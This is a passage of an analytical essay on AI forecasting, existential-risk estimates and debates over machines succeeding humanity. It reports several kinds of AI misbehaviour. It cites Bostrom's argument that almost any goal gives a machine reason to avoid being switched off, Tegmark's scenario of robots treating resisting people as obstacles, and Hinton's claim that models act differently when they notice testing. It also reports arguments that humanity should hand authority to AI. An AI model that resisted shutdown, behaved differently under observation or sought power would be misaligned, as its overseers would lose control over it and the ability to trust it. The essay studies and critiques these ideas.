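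Forecasters also misjudged what kind of effort would succeed. McCarthy thought the field needed ideas like Einstein's far more than a huge effort like the Manhattan Project. Better ideas have mattered a great deal, but companies have also spent far more than the Manhattan Project cost, and very large computers have made methods work that would have failed on the machines of 1977. Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from studying the brain in detail. Neural networks take their basic idea from the brain, but engineers trained them on text and pictures without first finding out how a brain understands either.

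### Religion, ideology and the truth of a forecast

These errors don't explain why people kept making such forecasts. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci has argued since 2006 that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat a pattern from Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises this argument. In ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, believers suffer in a corrupt world, God replaces it with a perfect one, and the faithful receive new bodies to live there.

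Geraci finds a counterpart for each part of this story. Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They are unhappy with bodies that learn slowly and die. They expect people to upload their minds into a new world of computation, which will spread through the universe. Moravec called this spread a "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil wrote of the universe "waking up". Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before the final transformation, and Geraci sees the same two stages in the belief that robots will create a paradise on Earth before machines replace living things.

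The resemblance is real, but it does not show where the ideas came from. Any story in which a bad present gives way to a good future will have the same basic parts. To show borrowing, Geraci would need evidence of what Moravec and Kurzweil had read or heard, or details too unusual for two people to invent separately. The two stages are his best candidate for such a detail, but they might also follow from the subject, since machines would probably become useful before they became powerful enough to replace anyone.

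The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, however, has argued that living on as software conflicts with most of what Christians have hoped for. Moravec got his hardware date by comparing the retina with robot vision programs, a method with no obvious religious counterpart. Geraci's thesis explains why the predicted ending appeals to people better than it explains the numbers in the forecasts.

In an essay in the same symposium, the computer scientist Syed Mustafa Ali makes a different criticism, that Geraci overlooks the history and politics of race and colonialism. On this view, it matters who feels threatened by the end of the world, because conquerors have already destroyed the worlds of many peoples. Ali's criticism is about whose hopes and fears get attention, not whether a machine will pass Kurzweil's test by 2029.

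In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered an ideological explanation. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, supporters of these movements want to enhance people, spread intelligence through space, reason better, do good efficiently or protect the far future. Gebru and Torres argued that the movements share a history going back to early twentieth-century eugenics, and that their hopes for a perfected humanity drive the race to build AGI.

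Their evidence includes passages in which members of these movements rank people by intelligence or look forward to a superior successor, as well as the members, meetings and donors that the movements have shared. The connection with eugenics is clear in Haldane, who openly imagined improving humanity through selective breeding. Texts can show that an idea existed and who repeated it, but they are much weaker evidence that it caused a company to build something, because money, rivalry and curiosity could produce the same decision.

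James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh objected to an earlier version of the theory. They said it treated a loose set of movements as something like a conspiracy and ignored the long tradition of left-wing futurism. Bernal, a communist, fits that tradition. The movements also disagree about what to do. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, while many effective altruists have spent years warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Shared ancestry may explain why both groups find the subject important, but it can't explain why they draw opposite conclusions.

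Neither explanation proves a forecast false. People sometimes believe true things for bad reasons, and Moravec's hope of leaving his body did not affect the price of graphics cards. A motive matters more when others must rely on the forecaster's judgement. If Kurzweil's hopes influenced how he marked his own predictions, for example, readers have good reason to prefer the volunteers' marks.

Gebru and Torres also argued that, regardless of anyone's motives, nobody could establish that AGI was safe. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no such purpose to test for. Gebru and Torres recommended building systems for particular tasks instead. A supporter of AGI could reply that we trust people, whose abilities are also general, after testing them on only a few tasks. The reply is weaker for machines with abilities as uneven as those of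 2026, since a model that can settle a famous conjecture may still mistake its own faulty experiment for a discovery.

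## How writers on existential risk changed the question

Most forecasters whose predicted dates have passed wanted to know what machines or civilisations would become. In the mid-1990s philosophers began to use the same material to ask how likely humanity is to lose its long future, and what people could do about it. Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed dangers from nuclear war to runaway nanotechnology, and in 2002 Bostrom named the subject existential risk and defined it.

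### A definition that needs a forecast

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Judging a loss of potential requires a long-run forecast, because the size of the loss depends on what humanity might have become. Bostrom relied partly on Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge. He thought that, if all went well, people could become "posthuman", with far longer lives and far greater mental powers.

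The definition has some odd consequences. A peaceful society whose technology stopped advancing for good would count as an existential disaster, so the galaxy Corbet imagined, where technology levels off a little above ours, would be full of such disasters. But the ending Krauss and Starkman predicted, in which civilisation finally runs out of usable energy, does not count. Bostrom thought such an ending "may indeed be the best we can hope for", because humanity would by then have achieved much of what it could. Physicists had been debating since 1979 whether life can last for ever, but the answer made little difference to him.

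Nick Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never become posthuman. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that achieves only a tiny part of what was possible, perhaps because one uploaded mind has taken control. In a "whimper", competition slowly wears away everything we value.

Bostrom also looked for evidence in the lack of any sign of alien life and in the doomsday argument, but he learned little from either. The Great Filter could well lie behind us, and he thought the doomsday argument did not apply to our actual situation. He therefore had to judge most of the dangers one at a time.

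### Where the odds came from

In his essay *The end is nigh* (1996), Leslie used the doomsday argument to raise his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from 5 to 40 per cent. This multiplies the odds by about 13, far less than the thousandfold shift in the example of two possible histories, so he seems to have discounted the argument heavily. His book was more hopeful. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* quotes it as putting the chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", and notes that Leslie chose not to combine his estimates for separate dangers. London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now* calls the doomsday argument a "probabilistic illusion". If it is, the essay's estimate should return to about 5 per cent.

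Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this his subjective opinion and gave no date for the disaster.

Martin Rees, whose 1969 paper on a collapsing universe helped start physical eschatology, turned to the present century in *Our Final Century* (2003). Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes him as saying that the odds are "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation will survive to 2100. The other outcomes include a collapse that leaves survivors who rebuild, as well as extinction. According to Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, he reached the figure by surveying all the ways humanity could destroy itself. Such a survey can show that there are many dangers but doesn't supply a probability for each, and The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* calls the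 figure "pretty much guesswork".

Two influential later books gave no overall odds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom focused on machines that outthink people and pursue goals nobody intended. He argued that we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures with advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017) and asked readers which they wanted. In one, which resembles Bernal's "human zoo", a machine keeps people much as a zoo keeps animals.

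The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the most detailed odds in *The Precipice* (2020). For each danger, he estimated the chance that it would destroy humanity's potential within the next hundred years, either by killing everyone or by causing a permanent collapse or tyranny.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in a billion |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
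| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other known human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals its makers did not intend | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

If the dangers are independent, the separate figures combine to about 18 per cent, which is close to Ord's total. More than half of this comes from AI, and nearly all the rest from engineered diseases and two catch-all categories.

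Ord's best-supported estimates are those for natural dangers. He explained his reasoning to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. Gott started from the same 200,000 years but used them to forecast our whole future, while Ord drew a conclusion only about dangers that have existed throughout that time. Even this limited use has a weakness, as Bostrom had pointed out in 2002, because people can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, however rare such planets are.

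Ord estimated the risk from AI by multiplying two guesses. He gave an even chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one in five chance that they would then lose control of their future. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, amoral, and out of control*, which prints Ord's discussion of AI, offers some support for the first guess by citing Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers, which gave an even chance by 2061. The second guess is Ord's own judgement. He pointed out that humans, unlike orangutans, control their future because of their unique mental abilities, and that a more intelligent machine would take away this advantage.

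Ord's total of one in six also depends on his forecast that people will respond to these dangers as they become obvious. He thought the risk would be about one in three if society went on mostly ignoring them.

In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for "transformative" AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubled the pace of science. He considered an intelligence explosion credible but not likely. If something more intelligent than humanity is now almost certain to arrive this century, the method Ord used in 2020 would put the risk from AI closer to one in five than one in ten, unless he has also become more hopeful about keeping control.

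### What one percentage point is worth

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what humanity stands to lose. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and asked how many human minds its stars could support as computer simulations:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations a second for each star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain = 10³⁸ minds

If a life lasts a century, each century's delay in settling these stars means 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom took his inputs mostly from the scientists and futurists. Bradbury had estimated how much computing a planet-sized computer could do with the energy of a star. The figure for the brain came from Kurzweil and Bostrom's own earlier work, and Moravec had a lower one. Ćirković had put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives a century by assuming that people could use all the order now being lost as stars burn. For readers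 who doubted that a computer could hold a mind, Bostrom also made an estimate based on ten billion ordinary people per star, which still gives 10²³ people.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be an argument for hurrying. His comparison depends only on the length of the future, not on the number of stars or minds. He took that length from astronomy, since galaxies last for billions of years.

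Suppose a civilisation among the stars would last a billion years, each equally valuable. Delaying it by ten million years would lose 1 per cent of its value, and an extra percentage point of existential risk would lose at least that much on average. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least ten million years, and a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in 100 million. If humanity has only an even chance of reaching the stars, a one-point reduction is worth a delay of about 20 million years, because a delay loses nothing if everyone dies first. If civilisation could last as long as Dyson's longest-lived stars, about 10¹⁴ years, a one-point reduction would be worth a delay of a trillion years.

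Physicists estimated how long the future could last, but the conclusion also depends on moral premises that physics can't provide. Bostrom assumed that we should add up the welfare of everyone who might ever live, and that a good life in a million years counts as much as one today. He also considered the view that we have duties only to people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On that view, extinction would mean that each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life, which is terrible but comparable with the harm done by poverty or disease.

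Speed matters more on this view, because people now alive might reach the stars themselves if technology advanced fast enough to keep them from dying of old age. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1 per cent, because technological forecasts have so often been wrong, which is a reason to doubt confident pessimists as well as optimists.

### How the two traditions differ

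There are exceptions to every row of this comparison, some of them among the earliest forecasters.

| Question | Most long-run forecasters | Most writers on existential risk | An exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the outcome fixed? | A trend, a physical law or evolution largely decides it | It depends on what people choose | Dyson thought intelligent beings might change the fate of the universe |
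| What kind of claim do they make? | What is possible, or when it will happen | How probable a disaster is | Bernal gave his scheme an even chance |
| Which period matters? | Often billions of years or more | This century, because it may decide the rest | Moravec and Kurzweil gave dates a few decades ahead |
| Are machines' goals a problem? | Rarely discussed | A central problem | Wiener warned about them in 1960 |
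| What should people do? | Usually not discussed | Reduce the risk | Butler wanted to destroy every machine |

Writers on existential risk focus on this century because they accept the astronomers' view of how long the future could be. Rees wrote in 2003 that the Sun has another six billion years, and that life might by then have spread from Earth across the galaxy. He argued that whether it does depends on choices made this century. In more recent writing, even the settlement of space is a near-term possibility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that AI could soon create.

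Earlier forecasters and writers on existential risk differ more over machines' goals. Hart and Tipler assumed that self-copying probes would do what their builders wanted, and Moravec expected intelligent machines to be humanity's heirs. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined someone asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns the whole solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. Wiener had already made the essential point, but he was thinking of machines that acted too fast for us to stop. Bostrom added that a machine might be too clever to stop.

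Good had seen the danger too, since he made everything depend on whether the machine was docile. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In notes from 1998, quoted by the film-maker James Barrat in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

Rees belongs to both traditions. He worried that technology might give ordinary citizens destructive power that only nuclear states had held, so that one person's mistake could kill everyone. But a reviewer for the New Statesman found him strangely untroubled by the idea that superintelligent machines might make our species obsolete.

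The idea of human extinction is older than either tradition. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan traces it to the Enlightenment. Religious stories had given the end of the world a meaning, usually a final judgement, whereas extinction would leave nobody to find meaning in it. Many early thinkers believed that nature would replace whatever it lost, or that other planets were full of people like us. The French philosopher Denis Diderot thought that if humans died out, they would reappear after hundreds of millions of years. People saw extinction as a much greater loss once they suspected that the universe might contain no other minds and might never produce any again. On Moynihan's account, writers on existential risk inherited this fear. They added a definition covering many dangers, estimates of their probability and an argument for putting them first.

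Writers on existential risk have disagreed about what to do. Bostrom proposed that people maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, and recommended slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. He argued that states might have to use force against a country that refused to control nanotechnology. In 2002 he counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help reduce the risks from other technologies. Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence, because nobody has shown that it would be safe or that anyone has the right to create it.

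### If the danger never goes away

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the higher the existential risk, the less valuable it is to reduce it, contrary to what people usually assume. If the risk stays high in every century, humanity probably has little future left to save.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of all the centuries after this one begins to depend on surviving it is

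v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk stayed at Ord's one in six per century, humanity would on average survive five full centuries, counting this one, and die out during the sixth. Halving a 20 per cent risk this century adds ten percentage points to our chance of survival, while halving a 2 per cent risk adds one. But the expected future is ten times as long at the lower risk, so each reduction is worth half a century of human life at its present value.

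If the risk stays at one in six per century, removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth about six years of human life at its present level. Bostrom valued the same reduction at ten million years of a civilisation spread across the stars. Most of the difference comes from an unstated assumption that the risk will be very low in later centuries. To have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need an average risk of no more than about one in two million per century.

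Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, for instance because more people live in them. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 495 times as much as the present century when the risk is 2 per cent, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20 per cent, because humanity is less likely to survive into the more valuable centuries.

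The main reply is that the risk may be high now but fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which our power has outrun our wisdom. Ord thinks this period can last only a few centuries, since we will either reduce the danger or fail to survive it. Thorstad accepts that this could make the argument work, and works out the conditions under which it would. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period. The unit is one century of human life at its present value.

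| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 200 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the danger must pass quickly, and the risk must then become tiny. Ord argues that a dangerous period cannot last long, but it could end in extinction. Removing human-made dangers would not be enough for humanity to last Bostrom's billion years. Ord puts the natural risk at up to about one in 10,000 per century, and at that rate humanity would last a million years on average, so later generations would have to reduce natural dangers as well.

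Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that international institutions and more far-sighted governments would help, but not by the factor of thousands that the argument requires. For example, China and India each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so if either acted on behalf of everyone, it would have less than seven times as many people to protect.

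The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a sensible society spends an increasing share of its resources on safety. In his model, existential risk may rise for centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Ord's biggest risks come from new technology. Even protective technology can be dangerous, since a system able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

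Settling other planets would protect people from a disaster confined to one planet, such as an asteroid strike, but perhaps not from a hostile machine that could travel between them. A well-designed superintelligence might manage all the other dangers. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside because it raises too many further questions. If superintelligence is the best hope of a safe future, the argument that reducing risk today is enormously valuable depends on another long-run forecast about machine intelligence.

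A *Summary* of another paper by Thorstad reports his view that leading models overstate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. Even in his simplest model, however, preventing extinction this century is worth a whole century of human life, which would justify a large effort. His objection undermines only the claim that the effort is worth vastly more than anything else people could do.

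### Odds nobody can check

A more basic objection is that the odds have no foundation. Humanity has never died out, so there is no record to test them against. Ord said that his figures were of the right order of magnitude but that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thinks this claim makes the figures sound far too precise. He is surprised that Ord puts the danger from general environmental damage ten times higher than the danger from natural pandemics. He is also unsure whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI includes machines that faithfully obey a tyrant.

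Ord replied that it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about these dangers without saying how likely he thought they were. A reader could take "serious risk" to mean one in ten or one in a million. This is a good reason to publish a number, but it does not make the number reliable, since the surveys described earlier show that such judgements can change enormously with the format of the question. Ord's figures are more useful for seeing which dangers worry him most than for calculating how much a society should spend on reducing them.

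Unreliable probability estimates do the most harm when someone multiplies them by an astronomical stake. With 10³⁸ lives in each century, even a one in a trillion chance of saving them seems to outweigh any ordinary good, but nobody can tell a chance that small from zero. Thorstad notes that philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Ord dislikes arguments from tiny probabilities and thinks the case for reducing existential risk should rest on risks that are large by ordinary standards.

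### Future people and present harms

Critics also object that stakes this large would outweigh every other concern. In 2002 Bostrom contrasted reducing existential risk with "feel-good projects", and in 2003 he wrote that utilitarians should make it "priority number one, two, three and four". Anyone who accepts this ranking without qualification must treat poverty or discrimination as a distraction, however many people suffer from it now. Gebru and Torres consider longtermists' attention to the far future part of what is wrong with the race to build AGI.

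The usual reply is that the people at risk include everyone alive today. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, without counting anyone in the future. There is also some evidence that concern about one harm need not displace concern about another. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made people worry more about it, but not less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But the experiments measured opinions, and critics also worry about how donors and governments divide money and staff.

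The reply based on today's population also depends on the disputed odds. If the risk this century is one in six, the danger to people alive today is reason enough to take it seriously. If the risk were one in a million, eliminating it would save 8,000 lives on average, and it could take priority over malaria only if we also counted the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

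## Whether replacement by machines would be a success or a loss

Existential risk includes the loss of humanity's potential, but the definition doesn't specify whether succession, the replacement of humans by machines, would be such a loss. Much of that potential might survive if the machines carried on what is valuable about people. Butler called for war on the machines and Bernal foresaw a "human zoo", but several scientists who expect succession have welcomed it.

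### Machines as humanity's children

Moravec gave this view its best-known image in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, descended from its minds instead of its bodies. He saw them this way because they could keep what people had learned and build on it. Children inherit our genes, but in a passage collected by organism.earth he complained that "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". He expected the machines to work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while we faded away like aged parents. In a review of the book, Rasmus quotes his assurance that what awaits us is "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" future. People who wanted to join it could move their minds into machines.

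Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from medicine. Doctors would replace worn-out organs, then parts of the brain, until nothing biological was left. He thought a copy of a brain could leave out most of the fine detail, because each part of a living system has evolved to tolerate variation in the smaller parts it depends on. The amount a person learns also seemed small enough to store. Experiments reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer suggested that people retain at most about two bits a second. At twelve hours a day, that comes to about three billion bits in a century, less than a compact disc holds. But the experiments tested memory for things like words and pictures, and Minsky only assumed that skills would take up no more room.

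Minsky answered the question in his title, *Will robots inherit the earth?*, with "Yes, but they will be our children," according to Quotewise. He saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them" because people would be turning themselves into machines.

Others have welcomed successors much less closely tied to particular people. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German pioneer of neural networks, expects AIs to leave the Earth because nearly all resources are elsewhere. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. He expects the machines to spread through the galaxy and beyond, with humans playing no significant part. He advises people to see humanity as a stepping stone towards greater complexity and to be content with that. He also expects little conflict, because AIs would mostly be interested in one another.

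In *Novacene* (2019), the British scientist James Lovelock expected electronic beings that would design themselves, think 10,000 times faster than people and regard us much as we regard plants. He was hopeful because he thought they would also need a cool planet, and living things help to keep the Earth cool. But while this would give the machines a reason to protect forests and plankton, it would not give them a reason to protect people.

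In *On the Future* (2018), Rees predicted that machines, which need no air and can last through long journeys in space, would dominate the far future. He suggested that thinking by biological brains might be a brief episode. He saw no reason to regret the machines' dominance if they were conscious, but thought the future would look bleak if they had no inner experience.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, has argued that people should accept succession and prepare for it. In a 2025 interview he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable:

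1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide for everyone how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so machines will become superintelligent.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power would pass to machines or to people enhanced by them. He thought we could choose to regard the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. For him, calling them "children" therefore expresses an attitude more than a fact about the machines.

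### Joy, Tegmark and Hinton

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected the comparison with children in his article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). He doubted that people who moved into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and he thought robots would "in no sense be our children". He also worried about accidents and malice. Robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines could all multiply, and making them might require only knowledge, without the rare materials needed for nuclear weapons. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

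In an October 2026 interview reported by the Ukrainian site Internetua, Max Tegmark compared superintelligent AI to a new species. He defined a species as something that can maintain its complexity and copy itself. Software can already copy itself, and capable robots might one day clear land, build factories and make more robots. He asked whether people would still be in charge after that and, if not, why they should agree to it. People keep horses because they find them useful or likeable, but destroy ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres, they might treat residents who resisted as an obstacle.

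Tegmark's definition is loose enough to include a computer virus, and it implies nothing about what goals the machines would have. His stronger argument is that people who expect humans to stay in charge do not explain how humans would control billions of machines that are smarter and faster than them and share knowledge almost instantly.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has called AIs "alien beings" and estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that they will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. His comparison is a good reason for caution if the figure is roughly right, but it does not answer Huang's objection.

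Hinton opposes succession even though he believes machines have subjective experience. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, quotes him as saying that AI has "just as much subjective experience as we do" and that it is hypocritical to give it fewer rights. Yet in another interview that month, shared online by reinheitsgebot (2026) in *AI Godfather*, he said he was willing to be "selfish" and choose humans. He proposes building machines that really care about us.

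### The dispute of November 2026

Most AI executives do not publicly call for machines to replace people, but in November 2026 they quarrelled over how much authority machines should have. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters drew a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

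Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. But he also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trained its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

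Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks on the subject.

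The distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear for a car but much less clear for an economy in which machines decide who gets what, since that is a large part of what governments do. Many small decisions to delegate can also add up, as Butler feared, and people could lose control without voting to give it up. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who worries that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics any more.

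Amodei's rivals presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating such phrases without changing what their companies were building. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says it is "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, so the proposal's effect depends heavily on where the limit is set. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and his office said Britain would use its 2027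 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight.

### Would anyone be there, and would it matter?

Minsky dismissed the idea that machines lack consciousness. He thought every proof of it assumed a "magical spark" that nobody could detect. He predicted that if people saw a machine try another approach whenever one failed, they would certainly think it was conscious. AI agents now do this routinely, and people still disagree about whether they are conscious. Hinton argues that models behave differently when they notice that someone is testing them, so they are aware of the test and therefore conscious. But "aware" can mean either having information or feeling something, and the behaviour is evidence only that the models have information about the test.

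Even conscious machines might not continue anything people care about. Schmidhuber values growing complexity, which almost any successor that thrived would provide. Moravec cared about accumulated knowledge, which machines could easily keep. Someone who cares most about friendship, humour or the natural world needs to know what the machines would want, which is hard to infer from their intelligence alone. Someone who cares about particular people, such as their own grandchildren, may find no successor good enough.

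Hinton's word "selfish" implies that preferring humans is a moral weakness. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that view in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who proposed to run the world for us, and thought it would be reasonable to resist them out of loyalty to humanity, even if they were better judges of what was good. Strict utilitarians would disagree, because they give a machine's happiness as much weight as a person's.

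### Whether people have a choice

Some people who say succession is inevitable do not welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently and called this "not my preferred outcome", but better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the belief that machines will take over the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the belief rests on a shared intuition that a takeover is inevitable, not on agreement that it is good. He rejects it partly because today's AI has put far fewer people out of work than those who hold it would once have predicted. He admits he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

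Sutton's fourth premise is the weakest. Humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, but the cleverest people do not usually run countries. Power also comes from laws, loyalty, money and weapons, and people still control most of these. His first premise is stronger, as Joy's own example shows. In 1972 countries agreed to ban biological weapons even though there was no world government, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for years afterwards. Countries would be just as tempted to cheat on a ban on superintelligence.

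Hinton also thinks AI development will not stop. But in an October interview summarised by Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he called for developers to prove that advanced models are safe before release, as drug companies must. This is consistent, because people who cannot prevent machines from surpassing them may still influence what kind of machines they build. He also said there might be only a year or two left to prepare. Sutton's argument gives no date, so succession could be centuries away even if all four of his premises are true.

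Whether anyone has the right to replace humanity with machines is a separate question from whether replacement can be prevented. Parents have children without asking their neighbours' permission, but those children do not normally take over the neighbours' world. A company that built humanity's successors would be deciding for everyone. Even if the successors turned out to be wise and happy, Tegmark's question of why people should agree to this would still need an answer.

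### Three tests of the comparison with children

Replacing a person's brain gradually offers the closest connection with humanity. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon copies a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain into a computer. The patient presses a button to switch between the layer and its copy, and if they notice no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. Chalmers has argued that experience would probably survive this sort of replacement. If it faded while the patient's behaviour stayed the same, the patient would still sincerely report vivid colours and pains that were no longer there, and Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

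If he is right, "child" is the wrong word, because the patient may simply have become a machine. Minsky's objection to talking about "us" and "them" makes sense in this case, but not for robots that engineers build from scratch, which may never have been any of us. Even a perfect copy leaves it unclear who has survived, because if the surgeon could make the copy without destroying the original, both would claim to be the patient.

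Moravec's comparison of machines to children fits better when the machines are trained on human writing, because they learn our languages, sciences and stories much as children do from adults. But they don't inherit the bodies and needs that make human children so similar to their parents, so a model may describe kindness perfectly without being kind. The companies that make them can also choose what goals to train them towards. Children need years of upbringing, and on the blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, who likes Moravec's comparison, asks how one would raise such children. If nobody knows, that is a reason to delay letting machines replace us.

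In the third case, machines that feel nothing run mines, factories and laboratories after people are gone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. Someone who values complexity or knowledge for its own sake could still call it a success, but anyone who thinks value requires conscious experience must call it a total loss.

| Case | What might continue | What we don't know | What is a matter of values |
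|---|---|---|---|
| A person's brain, replaced gradually | Memories, character and perhaps the person | Whether a working copy of a brain has experiences | Whether survival as a copy is what we care about |
| Machines trained on human writing | Languages, knowledge and some habits of thought | Whether they are conscious, and what they would want once they redesigned themselves | Whether cultural descent is enough, and who may decide for everyone |
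| An unconscious machine economy | Science and industry | Whether our successors would in fact be unconscious | Whether anything matters if nobody experiences it |

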